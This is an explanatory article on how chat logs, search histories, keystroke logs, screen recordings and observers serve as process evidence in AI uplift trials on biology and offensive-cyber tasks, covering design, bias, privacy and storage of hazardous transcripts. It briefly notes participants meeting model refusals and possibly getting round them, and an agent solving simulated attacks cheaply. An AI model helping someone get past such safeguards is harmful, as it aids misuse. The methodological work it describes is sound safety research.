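# Interaction logs, screen recordings and keystroke data as process evidence in AI uplift trials

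## What process evidence is and why an uplift trial needs it

An uplift trial is a study, usually randomised, that measures how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Some trials cover ordinary work such as programming. Others come from AI safety, where researchers and governments want to know whether a chatbot would help someone make a dangerous virus or break into a computer network. These safety trials measure what *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model beyond what conventional tools already allow.

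Process evidence is the record of how participants worked, which researchers use to check their interpretation of the final scores. It includes chat transcripts, search histories, screen recordings, event logs and keystroke logs. An event log is a time-stamped list of actions such as prompts, searches, page visits and submissions. A keystroke log is a time-stamped record of typing, deleting and pasting, and may include the text itself.

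Suppose two people in an uplift trial both have access to a chatbot, receive the same question and submit the same correct answer. One spent three hours with the chatbot, asking for explanations and checking them. The other pasted the question into a search engine, copied the answer from a web page and never opened the chat. The trial's results show two successes with AI access, but AI contributed to only one of them, and the other depended on someone happening to have put the question on the web. Their scores are identical, but someone with an event log could tell the two people apart in a minute.

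### The two arms and the intention-to-treat estimate

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to an AI arm, which gets access to AI, or a control arm, which gets the same task and ordinary resources, such as a search engine, but no AI. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in skill, patience or familiarity with computers. Random assignment evens out those differences on average, so researchers can attribute a gap in outcomes, such as the share of participants who finish or the time they take, to AI access.

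The usual way to report the gap is the intention-to-treat estimate, the difference between the arms as randomised, whatever participants did:

intention-to-treat estimate = average outcome in the AI arm − average outcome in the control arm

Participants count in the arm they were assigned to, even if someone in the AI arm ignored the chatbot or someone in the control arm secretly used one. People who ignore a chatbot may be the most able participants or the least interested, so dropping them would leave two groups that are no longer comparable.

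Comparing people by the arm they were assigned to estimates the effect of being offered AI, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, using AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%. If half of the AI arm never opens the chat, and those people are otherwise like the rest, the arm produces 15 successes from users and 5 from non-users. The estimate is then 10 percentage points, although the effect of use is 20. The lower figure is the right one for some purposes, since people outside trials also ignore tools they have, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would gain. Statisticians can estimate the effect on people who use AI if given access and do not otherwise (the complier effect), but only with a record of who used it.

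### Four trials

Four trials supply most of the worked examples in this field, and they differ a good deal in design.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, named after the organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that ran it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI arm (77 people) could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the control arm (76 people) could use only the web. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These are intention-to-treat figures, so the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions count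 as non-completers.

That result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. The team had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and with so few completions in either arm, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Unlike the headline result, the records of intermediate steps show a difference between the arms, with a higher completion rate in the AI arm for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an effect of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect.

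The Scale and SecureBio study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Assignment was not fully random. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds each worked in one condition, while the other ten alternated between AI and no AI from task to task. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The effect is large, but the 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of accuracies, since its interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio and 17 divided by 5 is only about 3.4.

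The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a cyber trial with less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, assigned half of 157 participants to AI tools and half to control groups, and asked them to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. The models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds.

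*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial did not study attackers, but its records of working behaviour are unusually rich. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 pieces of real work, and the trial randomised whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They also reported the task times themselves, task by task, so the contrast is between two kinds of report by the same people. Even so, it is a strong reason not to rely on what participants remember about how AI helped them.

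All the models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes do not describe current systems. RAND showed this for its own trial in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which the model carries out the work itself, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Participants in the trial had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

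### Response processes in educational testing

Exam designers faced the problem of the two identical scores long before chatbots existed. The 2014 edition of *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On this definition, validity is a property of the claims people base on a score, not of the test itself, and the same score may support one claim but not another.

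The *Standards* list five sources of evidence for such a claim: the content of the test, the processes people use to respond to it, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other measurements, and the consequences of testing. According to *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014), the 1999 edition was the first to name response processes explicitly, although interest in how people arrive at their answers is about as old as the idea of validity.

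Messick (1995) gives the field's standard account of two ways a test can go wrong. It may miss part of what it should measure (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may depend on something else (construct-irrelevant variance). Both problems occur in uplift trials. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the Active Site trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so it covers only part of what a real project would demand. If the answer to a biology question is on the web, some participants' scores will reflect their skill with a search engine.

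*Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (Ercikan and Pellegrino, 2017) defines response processes as the thoughts, strategies and behaviours of people as they read a task and work out a solution. Testers study these processes by asking people to think aloud, tracking their eyes, timing their answers and logging their clicks. Testers have long used response times to catch people who guess, because they answer faster than anyone could read the question.

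In the same volume, Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy describe a more ambitious example, work by Carpenter, Just and Shell on progressive matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the rule behind a pattern of figures. The three wrote a computer program that solved the puzzles by a fixed set of rules, and found that its success from item to item correlated at 0.9 with that of college students. Students might have got similar scores by a different method, such as picking up on some surface feature of the answer options, so the researchers also tracked students' eyes and recorded what they said as they worked. The successful solutions largely followed the steps that the program's rules would predict.

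Medical educators apply the same framework to simulators, where trainees treat a mannequin or a computer-generated patient. Simulators resemble uplift trials more closely than school examinations do, because the simulated task stands in for one that would be too dangerous to set, and people can become good at the simulator without becoming good at medicine.

Ercikan and Pellegrino stress that this kind of evidence supports a claim to a greater or lesser degree but does not settle it, and that it cannot replace other sources of evidence. Kane and Mislevy recommend writing out the full interpretation and first testing the assumptions most open to doubt.

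### Use, strategy and shortcuts

An uplift trial on a dangerous task is taken to show, roughly, that AI access would change a real attacker's chance of success about as much as it changed the participants'. Three assumptions in this interpretation are open to serious doubt, and process evidence is relevant to each.

The most basic assumption is that the AI arm used AI and the control arm did not. Adherence is the degree to which participants followed their arm's rules on AI use, and contamination is AI use by participants in the control arm. Because a person can read a chatbot's answer and disregard it, researchers also look for uptake, the appearance of AI output in what the participant then did or submitted. Poor adherence usually hides an effect, as in the invented trial above, but participants' expectations can also make an effect look larger. Participants know whether they have a chatbot,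 and Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting expectations may bias their estimate. If people in the AI arm keep going longer because they believe they have an advantage, their extra successes count as uplift even where the chatbot did not help. An attacker with a chatbot might also persist longer for this reason, so not all of this is an artefact. Still, a large gain among people whose logs show almost no chat would be a warning sign of such bias.

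The next assumption is that participants worked as a real attacker plausibly would. Researchers can check this by comparing participants' steps with a reference path, a sequence of steps designed by an expert to achieve the task in the real setting. Participants may well do worse with AI than an attacker would. In the Scale and SecureBio study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices left much of the available help unused. In the RAND cyber trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals from the model, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A volunteer who gives up after a refusal lowers the uplift estimate just as much as one who never opens the chat for lack of interest, but the security implications differ because a more persistent person might have got round the safeguard.

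Weak effort in the control arm has the opposite effect. If control participants give up sooner than an attacker would, their scores are too low and the trial overstates uplift. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for performance. The team reasonably offers this as a reason to think that participants did not cheat, but it also gave the controls little reason to keep searching after a fruitless hour. Search histories would help show whether they gave up too soon.

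Finally, the interpretation assumes that participants did not succeed through shortcuts, which are methods that work in the trial but would not work in the real situation it stands for. Some participants in the Scale and SecureBio study found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data early for one benchmark. For the other, it judged the number of such questions to be minimal and asked participants not to look at the answers. The team is confident that they complied, but a search log would be better evidence.

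Researchers can also give participants a shortcut by accident. On a virology design problem in the same study, participants received the published paper that describes the underlying method. The control arm scored 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534. This was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI did not help, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading task. In cyber trials, often nobody is defending the target system, so an attack that any alert administrator would notice still counts as a success.

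A shortcut can inflate or shrink the estimate, depending on who can reach it. The table below uses the same invented trial, in which AI use raises success from 10% to 30%. Its last column shows performance with AI divided by performance without it, the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose as the main measure of uplift.

| What happens in the trial | Successes per 100, AI arm | Successes per 100, control arm | Difference in points | Ratio |
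|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adheres and there is no shortcut | 30 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Half of the AI arm never opens the chat | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| The same, and a fifth of the control arm uses AI | 20 | 14 | 6 | 1.4 |
| A fifth of each arm finds the answer online | 44 | 28 | 16 | 1.6 |
| The chatbot gives a fifth of the AI arm an answer it has memorised | 44 | 10 | 34 | 4.4 |

Three of the four faults make AI look less helpful than it is, though this proves little because the numbers are made up. But such faults are easy to imagine, and they are hard to spot because a finding of little or no difference looks unremarkable. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for larger samples and more lenient statistical corrections. Larger samples would not fix any of the faults in the table. If half the people given the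 chatbot ignored it, a trial with ten thousand people in each arm would still produce the wrong ratio, only with a narrower margin of error.

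## Deciding what to record, and how recording affects participants

Researchers can catch faults like these only if they have kept the right records, and they have to choose what to record before the trial starts. A team that did not log web searches during a trial cannot recover them afterwards. But recording everything is expensive, captures passwords and private messages along with the evidence, and can change how people work.

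Deciding what to record is easier if researchers start from the three assumptions about use, strategy and shortcuts. For each assumption, they write down what behaviour they need to see and what result would count against their interpretation of the scores. A process indicator is a number or category, such as minutes spent in chat, that they compute from the records to represent a behaviour. The plan below is for an imaginary trial, and its thresholds are invented.

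| Question | Behaviour | Process indicator | Data source | Result that would count against the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did participants use AI as their arm required? | People in the AI arm consult the chatbot about the task | Share of the arm who sent at least ten prompts on the task | Chat log | Fewer than 80% reach ten prompts |
| | People in the control arm work without AI | Share of the arm who visited an AI site | Browser history | More than 5% did |
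| | People in the AI arm act on the answers | Share of successful submissions with content from an earlier AI answer | Chat log and saved drafts | Most successes contain none |
| Did they work as a real attacker plausibly would? | People keep trying after a failure | Time between the first failed attempt and the last action | Event log | The typical control participant stops with half the time left |
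| | People attempt the steps that the real task demands | Share of the reference path attempted | Step records, observers' notes | Many successes skip a step that a real project could not skip |
| Did they succeed by a shortcut? | People find the answer already written out | Visits to pages that contain the task's text or its answer | Search and browser history | More than one success in ten follows such a visit |

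The last column is the hardest to fill in, because researchers must commit in advance to which results would undermine their own trial. Filling it in also helps them spot weak indicators. If nobody on the team can name a value of "minutes spent in chat" that would change how they read the scores, they probably don't need to measure it.

### Registering indicators and thresholds in advance

A single chat log can yield dozens of indicators, and the choice among them can change what a trial seems to show. Suppose an AI arm of 100 people did no better than the controls. In that arm, 95 people sent at least one prompt, 70 sent at least ten and 40 sent at least fifty. Researchers who doubt that AI helps could accurately report that 95% of the arm used it, while researchers who think it helps could accurately report that only 40% used it seriously. If the team registers the indicator and its threshold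 in a dated document before the trial, it can't choose them to fit the results. The team may want to keep that document private until the trial ends, since participants who read it would learn how the team looks for rule-breaking.

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues set a low threshold for engagement. They required only one documented interaction, which could be a chatbot query, a web search or attendance at a training event. Someone in the AI arm could therefore have ignored the chatbots for eight weeks and still counted as engaged. The per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the study plan, also required attendance at 35 of the 39 sessions or early success on all five tasks. This meant it filtered mainly on attendance and could provide little information about people who attended every day but didn't use the chatbots.

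The team examined how heavily people used AI in an analysis it had not planned in advance, using the average number of tokens per session (tokens are the words and word fragments that models process). Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. But the odds ratio was 1.39 with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with both no link and a substantial one.

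Plans sometimes have to change. The Active Site team lowered the passing mark for its virus-production task after the trial had ended, because it had been able to supply only small amounts of one material. It made the change before unblinding, when the people analysing the data did not yet know who had been in which arm. Blinding works less well for process evidence, because anyone who reads a chat log knows that it came from the AI arm. Thresholds for chat indicators should therefore be based on a pilot or set by someone who has not seen the trial's logs.

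An indicator can be precise and properly registered and still not measure what researchers intend. Goldhammer, Hahnel and colleagues (2021), in *From byproduct to design factor*, argue that researchers need to validate indicators drawn from log data much as they validate test scores. They recommend designing the task so that a logged action has few possible meanings, and then testing the interpretation. Researchers can check whether the indicator correlates with other measures as expected, or run an experiment that should change it. For token counts, a pilot could ask half of its participants to rely heavily on the chatbot and the other half to use it as little as possible. If the counts barely differed, perhaps because one long reply can contain more tokens than ten careful questions, they would be a poor measure of reliance.

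### Comparing the data sources

The seven common sources differ most in what they leave out and in how much work they create later.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Cost of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Prompts and replies, usually with times and the model's name | Whether the person read, believed or used a reply; AI use on other platforms | Low for counts, high for close reading |
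| Browser history | Search terms and pages visited | How much of a page the person read; anything outside the browser | Low, apart from sorting sites into types |
| Window focus | Which program or tab was in front, and for how long | Where the person was looking; phones, paper and laboratory benches | Low, once researchers have dealt with idle time |
| Screen video | Everything visible on the screen, including things nobody planned to measure | Work away from the screen; the reasons for an action | Very high, at least an hour of viewing per hour of work |
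| Keystroke log | Typing, deleting and pasting, with exact times | Where retyped text came from; the reason for a pause | Low for counting pastes, high for interpreting pauses |
| Laboratory notebook | Plans, results and reasons in the participant's own words | Whatever the participant forgot or left out; exact times | Fairly high, because an expert has to read uneven notes |
| Human observer | Physical actions, misused equipment, visible confusion | Thoughts; anything that happens while the observer looks away | Very high, with staff time for every session |

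The amount of material to review grows quickly with the length of a trial. In the Active Site trial, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. Watching recordings of all of it at normal speed would take one person, working 2,000 hours a year, more than eleven years. The chat logs are more manageable but still large. At the reported average of 23 prompts a day, 77 people would have sent roughly 65,000 prompts.

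Researchers can record video of every session and watch only some of it. The obvious sessions to watch are those where the records that are easier to review look odd, such as when a participant succeeds with almost no chat and no searches. Researchers also need to watch a random sample of ordinary sessions, because behaviour that looks suspicious in a flagged recording may be just as common in those.

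People who run uplift trials seem to value these records. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews from summer 2025 with 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Several stressed that uplift studies produce unusually rich interaction logs, which let researchers audit participants' behaviour in detail after the trial. The experts thought this analysis could complement a sound design but not replace one. They also favoured measuring sub-tasks, so that a complex task yields some information even when few people finish it. This advice is general and does not specify which logs are worth collecting. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, although companies run their own uplift studies and publish few details about them.

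### Gaps in chat logs

Chat logs are the obvious first thing to record, but researchers often depend on what a company's product lets them export. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues counted prompts with automated scripts but could count image uploads only for OpenAI and Gemini, because the data from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all the tokens in the trial, did not include files.

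This gap affects one of the paper's explanations for its result, that participants may have failed to get the best out of the models. The paper reports that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, but that figure would include someone who photographed their cells every day and showed the pictures only to Claude. The number of such participants is unknown, so the arm may have made better use of the models than the figure implies.

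In the Scale and SecureBio study, Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by giving participants one platform that connected to many models and logged queries automatically. The exception was Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report that participants had to export as a PDF and upload themselves. They used it in 37.5% of tasks in the AI arm, so the automatic logs missed much of the help they received. An exported report preserves what the tool wrote but may omit the exact request, and it cannot show when the participant read the report or which parts they skipped. If the 37.5% comes from the uploads, a task would also be counted as not using Deep Research if the participant forgot to upload the report.

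A rehearsal would reveal most such gaps. A team member can spend an hour uploading a photograph, editing an earlier prompt, deleting a conversation and switching models, as an awkward participant might, and then check what the export contains. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as additional pilot participants. The same runs could test the logging at little extra expense, though agents would not make all the mistakes that people make.

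The log should also identify the exact model behind each reply. Another expert described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, while a study was being planned. The team could no longer use the earlier version. Models can also change through openly announced releases, as when the Active Site participants gained access to GPT-5 when it was released on 7 August 2025, six weeks into an eight-week trial. Without dates and model names, researchers cannot tell whether answers improved because participants had learned to ask better questions or because the model had changed.

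When a server log exists, it is usually better evidence about the conversation than participants' later accounts. Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but they write more carefully in the body of the paper that 89.6% gave no indication of such difficulty. The figure comes from automated coding of participants' writing, mostly free text. After each task, participants were asked about moments when the model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not directly about refusals. A person who met several refusals and didn't mention them would count among the 89.6%. The safeguards may well have been weak, but counting refusals in the platform's logs would have been a more direct test.

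### Records of searching, reading and writing

Even a complete chat log covers only the work done in the chat, so Hong and colleagues ran Veriato, a commercial program for monitoring computer users, and Webtime Tracker, a browser extension that times visits to websites. Together these recorded application use, time in the active window, documents and screen time. People in the AI arm used chatbots more than any single website and ran fewer searches than the controls did. In the exit survey, however, both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any individual chatbot. Chat logs alone would have missed participants' use of YouTube.

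Time in the active window is a crude measure of attention, especially in a laboratory. A novice who copies a technique from a video frame by frame and one who leaves the video running while working at the bench can produce the same record. Screen video would help distinguish some of these cases, but not when the person has walked away from the computer.

For written work, the main question is often whether an AI answer ended up in the submission. A keystroke log can show this in the simplest case, where a participant pastes in 400 characters a few seconds after the chatbot produced them. It is less useful when participants read an answer and paraphrase it, which is arguably what a capable user would do.

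Saving the work in progress is a cheaper alternative. The essay-writing study in *Authorship Drift* (2026) is a good example to follow. Its software stored the prompt, the model's reply and the current state of the essay at every turn, with timestamps. A researcher can compare the essay before and after each reply and see what changed, including changes in the participant's own words.

Zhang and colleagues collected similar but coarser data. Every 30 minutes, participants in both arms submitted their best answer so far and a confidence score from 1 to 100. Scores in the AI arm rose over time on most benchmarks, while scores in the control arm stayed largely flat. The half-hourly answers cannot show which search or prompt produced an improvement, but they narrow the possibilities to a 30-minute stretch of the log.

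### Physical work and the Los Alamos pilot

Software records are much less informative when the task is physical laboratory work. Participants in the Active Site trial kept laboratory notebooks in Google Drive, which recorded plans and results that a browser tracker would miss. They also had to submit forms to request materials for the molecular cloning task, which gave the team a dated record of what each person asked for. The AI arm submitted its first requests sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The chat transcripts show that the models often recommended the wrong materials, which helps explain the similar rates.

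A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States went further and put observers in the room. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the web and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the web. Each could attempt the three-day procedure twice.

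On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. The main daily sign of success was whether the bacteria had grown overnight. Chemical tests of the final samples confirmed proinsulin for three people with AI and two without, so two of the seven who had passed every stage had no confirmed product. The groups were too small to measure uplift well, but the results show that a team can record every step of a task as complete and still miss a failure.

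The most informative observations came from an earlier phase, in which volunteers talked to a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. The model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A transcript would include the instruction, but a coder who had never seen the machine would have no reason to doubt it, while an observer could see a confused volunteer looking for the button. Some volunteers also found the model's interruptions distracting or struggled to position the camera, and volunteers generally ended up relying on text instructions. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve the equipment problem, although volunteers complained that its long replies slowed them down.

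Observers can also alter the result. Experts offered help to Los Alamos participants who got stuck, such as suggesting how to write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before second attempts. This let the team see more of the procedure, but the completion rates partly reflect the experts' help. Only people with AI could benefit from help with a prompt, though the controls may have received other kinds of help. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this help makes the controls' high success rate hard to interpret.

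They recommend that several observers take notes independently, under clear rules about when to step in. Observers should write down what people do and avoid guessing what they think or feel. The team also recommends dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. Otherwise, records of the later steps would come only from participants good enough to reach them, and those participants might differ between the two arms.

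Romero-Severson and colleagues also draw a more radical conclusion, that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how people use AI. The red button supports part of their case, since no one would have registered an indicator for it in advance. But free-form notes leave even more room for selective reading than an unregistered threshold does, and a government deciding whether to restrict a model will want to know how large the effect is. A sensible compromise is to register a few indicators, let observers note anything else, and treat what they notice as hypotheses for the next trial.

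### Consent, passwords and other people's data

The Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot both obtained ethics board approval and written consent from participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend ethics review even where the law does not require it. General consent to "data collection" is not enough for process evidence, because people who expect researchers to read their chats may not expect them to have a list of every window they opened. The consent form should list each type of record, who will see it and when the team will delete it. It need not explain how the team will turn the records into indicators, because knowing this could encourage participants to work towards the measure.

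The clearest danger is passwords, because a keystroke log that stores text will capture every one a participant types. A screen recording can also capture whatever appears in a notification. Study accounts with throwaway passwords remove most of the risk. Researchers can also configure the logger to save only the type, time and length of each action. A large paste is still visible in such a log, but its contents are not.

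Much of the protection comes from separating the study from participants' private lives. Active Site provided laptops and phones for use only during sessions, and blocked email and messaging on them. The block was meant to stop participants from getting outside help, but it also meant there was little private correspondence for the monitoring software to collect. Privacy is much harder to protect in a trial where people work on their own computers for weeks. Such a trial can offer a button to pause recording, but pauses leave gaps in the data that look like idle time.

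Screen recordings can also include people who never agreed to take part, such as a friend whose message pops up or a colleague who commented on a shared document. In a laboratory, a microphone picks up everyone nearby. Recording only the task window, and leaving sound off unless the plan needs it, avoids most of this.

Removing names does not fully protect participants' identities. Zhang and colleagues told participants to leave personal information out of their notes, which relies on people noticing what might identify them. Active Site gave each person a random code for the data and an animal pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use, which helped to hide their identity and trial arm from staff. But these measures give much less protection if a participant tells a chatbot where they study and what they do at weekends, so someone still has to check the transcripts before sharing them.

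### Storing hazardous content

In a trial about dangerous capabilities, the logs may themselves be dangerous. A successful participant's chat log contains advice that a novice managed to follow, in the order they needed it, including corrections to their mistakes. It is the best evidence of how AI helped, and also the record a malicious reader would most want. Active Site kept its physical tasks harmless, but it used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the logs of such a trial could contain answers that the models' public versions would withhold.

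The usual precautions for sensitive data matter more here. The team should encrypt the transcripts, store them separately from participants' personal details and let only a few named people read them. It should also keep track of every copy, because sending transcripts to a transcription company or an outside AI model for coding puts them on someone else's servers. Commercial monitoring software may also store its data on outside servers from the start.

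Keeping the raw logs secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the analysis. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured tiered access, in which the public sees a summary and approved reviewers see more, and advisory boards judge the risks. Active Site had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts that authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent. For process evidence, a team could publish its indicators and codebook (the written rules for labelling the records) and let a few vetted reviewers recode a sample of transcripts.

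Deletion involves a similar trade-off. Paskov and colleagues deleted their interview recordings once they had anonymised transcripts, which is reasonable when only the words matter. Reducing a screen recording to a list of events loses far more, and a later coder may want to check something the list left out. The team should still set a deletion date before the trial, because afterwards it will be easy to find reasons to keep the video longer.

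### Whether recording changes behaviour

People may behave differently when they know someone is watching, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect. In an uplift trial, controls may be less tempted to use AI secretly, which would make the comparison cleaner. But people in the AI arm may be too embarrassed to ask a naive question or too cautious to press a model that has refused, which would make AI look less useful. Participants in both arms may also work harder than they would unobserved. The Active Site trial, the Scale and SecureBio study and the Los Alamos pilot recorded both of their groups, so none can show how large these effects were.

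Recording both arms in the same way does not guarantee that the effects cancel out. The clearest risk comes from measurements that interrupt people while they use AI. In the essay-writing study, participants had to rate their trust in the model and their confidence in their own ability before they could send another prompt. *Authorship Drift* explains that the software locked both the prompt box and the essay until they answered, to encourage reflection. This makes sense in a study of how trust develops, but in an uplift trial it would add a little effort to every prompt. Some people would probably send fewer and longer prompts, or reconsider answers they would otherwise have accepted. The control arm sends no prompts and would not be interrupted, so the measurement could change the difference between the arms.

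The study asked participants afterwards whether the ratings had influenced how they used the model, and any trial with interruptions should do the same. Their answers can reveal annoyance or distraction, but people are poor judges of what they would have done without the interruptions. In a less intrusive step after the task, participants also looked through a timeline of their own conversation and explained their ratings. An uplift trial could save all its questions for a review like this, though people will have forgotten some of their reasons by then.

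The Scale and SecureBio study required half-hourly answers from both arms, which seems fairer, but the schedule may still have affected the arms differently. Zhang and colleagues let participants finish early if they judged that they had made no substantive progress since the previous checkpoint, so participants were prompted to consider their progress every 30 minutes. Controls, whose scores barely moved, would have had more reason to stop. If many did, the recording schedule shortened their search and inflated the estimate of uplift. Submission times could show whether controls left earlier, but not whether the checkpoints were the cause.

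Researchers may also rely on monitoring instead of giving participants a reason to follow the rules. Some of the experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues recommended watching for AI use among controls and removing those who break the rules. Several emphasised incentives to comply, and there was also support for an "amnesty" at the end of the trial, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. An amnesty can reveal AI use on a private phone, which study software would not record. Researchers who remove rule-breakers should also report the intention-to-treat estimate. Paying participants for success can backfire by giving controls a reason to cheat.

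A pilot is the best place to measure the effect of recording. Researchers could randomly assign half of the people in each arm to the full set of ratings, checkpoints and observers, and the other half to silent background logging. If the extra measurement changes the number of prompts, the time people spend or their success rate, the team can drop it before the main trial. A small pilot would detect only large effects, but those are the most likely to distort the result. This design cannot show how background logging itself affects behaviour, because a group without logging would provide only final scores to compare.

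## Turning raw logs and recordings into a timeline

At the end of a session, researchers may have a chat export, a browser history, a window-focus log and a video, each with its own clock. To compute a measure such as "minutes spent in chat", they have to merge these into one timeline, a list of intervals each labeled with the participant's activity. They align the clocks, remove duplicates, mark missing stretches, group events into episodes, set a rule for what counts as idle time, assign each interval to an activity, and check a sample against the video. Most of these steps involve choices that can change the result, so the registered plan should include the rules.

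### Merging the files

The same event can have different timestamps in different sources. A chat server may store times in Greenwich time while the laptop uses local time, and a video file may record only the time since recording began. The simplest remedy is to create an event that appears in every source. A researcher can type a set phrase into the chat at the start and end of each session, with the camera pointed at the screen. Comparing the two events also shows whether a clock drifted during the session, since one that is 40 seconds fast at the start may be 48 seconds fast four hours later.

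corrected time = recorded time − starting error − (drift per hour × hours elapsed)

If a laptop's clock is 40 seconds fast when a session begins at 9:00 and gains two seconds an hour, an action stamped 11:00:44 took place at 11:00:00. Errors of this size hardly affect total hours, but they can reverse the order of events. If the clock is instead 40 seconds slow, a participant who copied a chatbot's answer may seem to have pasted it before the chatbot wrote it.

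Removing duplicates comes after aligning the clocks, because until then copies of the same event carry different times. A browser extension and a monitoring program may both record the same page visit, and a chat program may resend a prompt after a dropped connection. But participants also repeat prompts on purpose, perhaps to get past a refusal, and deleting those repeats would erase evidence of persistence. It is safer to merge only records that share an identifier, or that two different tools logged within a second or so of each other, and to keep the original files.

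A log can have a gap because the logger crashed or because the participant did nothing. Researchers can tell which happened if the logger writes a line every minute regardless of what the participant does. If those lines continue through the gap, the participant was inactive; otherwise, data is missing. The team should report missing time separately, because counting it as idle would understate how much participants with faulty equipment worked.

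### Episodes and idle rules

An episode is a series of events that belong to one piece of work, such as asking the chatbot about an error, looking up a term from its reply and correcting a file. Splitting a log into sessions, by time, is easier than splitting it into episodes. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) proposes ending a session after an hour without activity, which worked for most of the activity logs it examined. For new data, it recommends first plotting the gaps between events on a logarithmic scale and looking for a valley between one minute and one day.

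The same paper criticises earlier work for confusing sessions with tasks. A participant may work on three tasks in one session, or return to an unfinished task after lunch. A time threshold can separate the sessions, but someone has to read the content to work out which task each part of the log belongs to.

An idle rule sets how long a gap between actions can last before researchers stop counting it as work. Published values differ by a factor of ten. *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020), a study of online homework, chose 57 minutes (0.95 hours), the value at which its estimates of working time best matched a second log from the course's learning management system. *Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model* (2018) fitted a statistical model to each user's pattern of clicks. This gave a threshold of 322 seconds (just over five minutes) for a group of Harvard's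 online courses.

If a student clicks once and then again 20 minutes later, the 57-minute rule counts the whole gap as work and the 322-second rule treats it as idle. Either could be right, but a student who solves problems on paper may do their best work in such a gap. Agreement between two logs only weakly confirms a threshold, because both can miss the same work on paper. The click model's estimates correlated strongly with course completion and grades, but many crude measures of effort would too.

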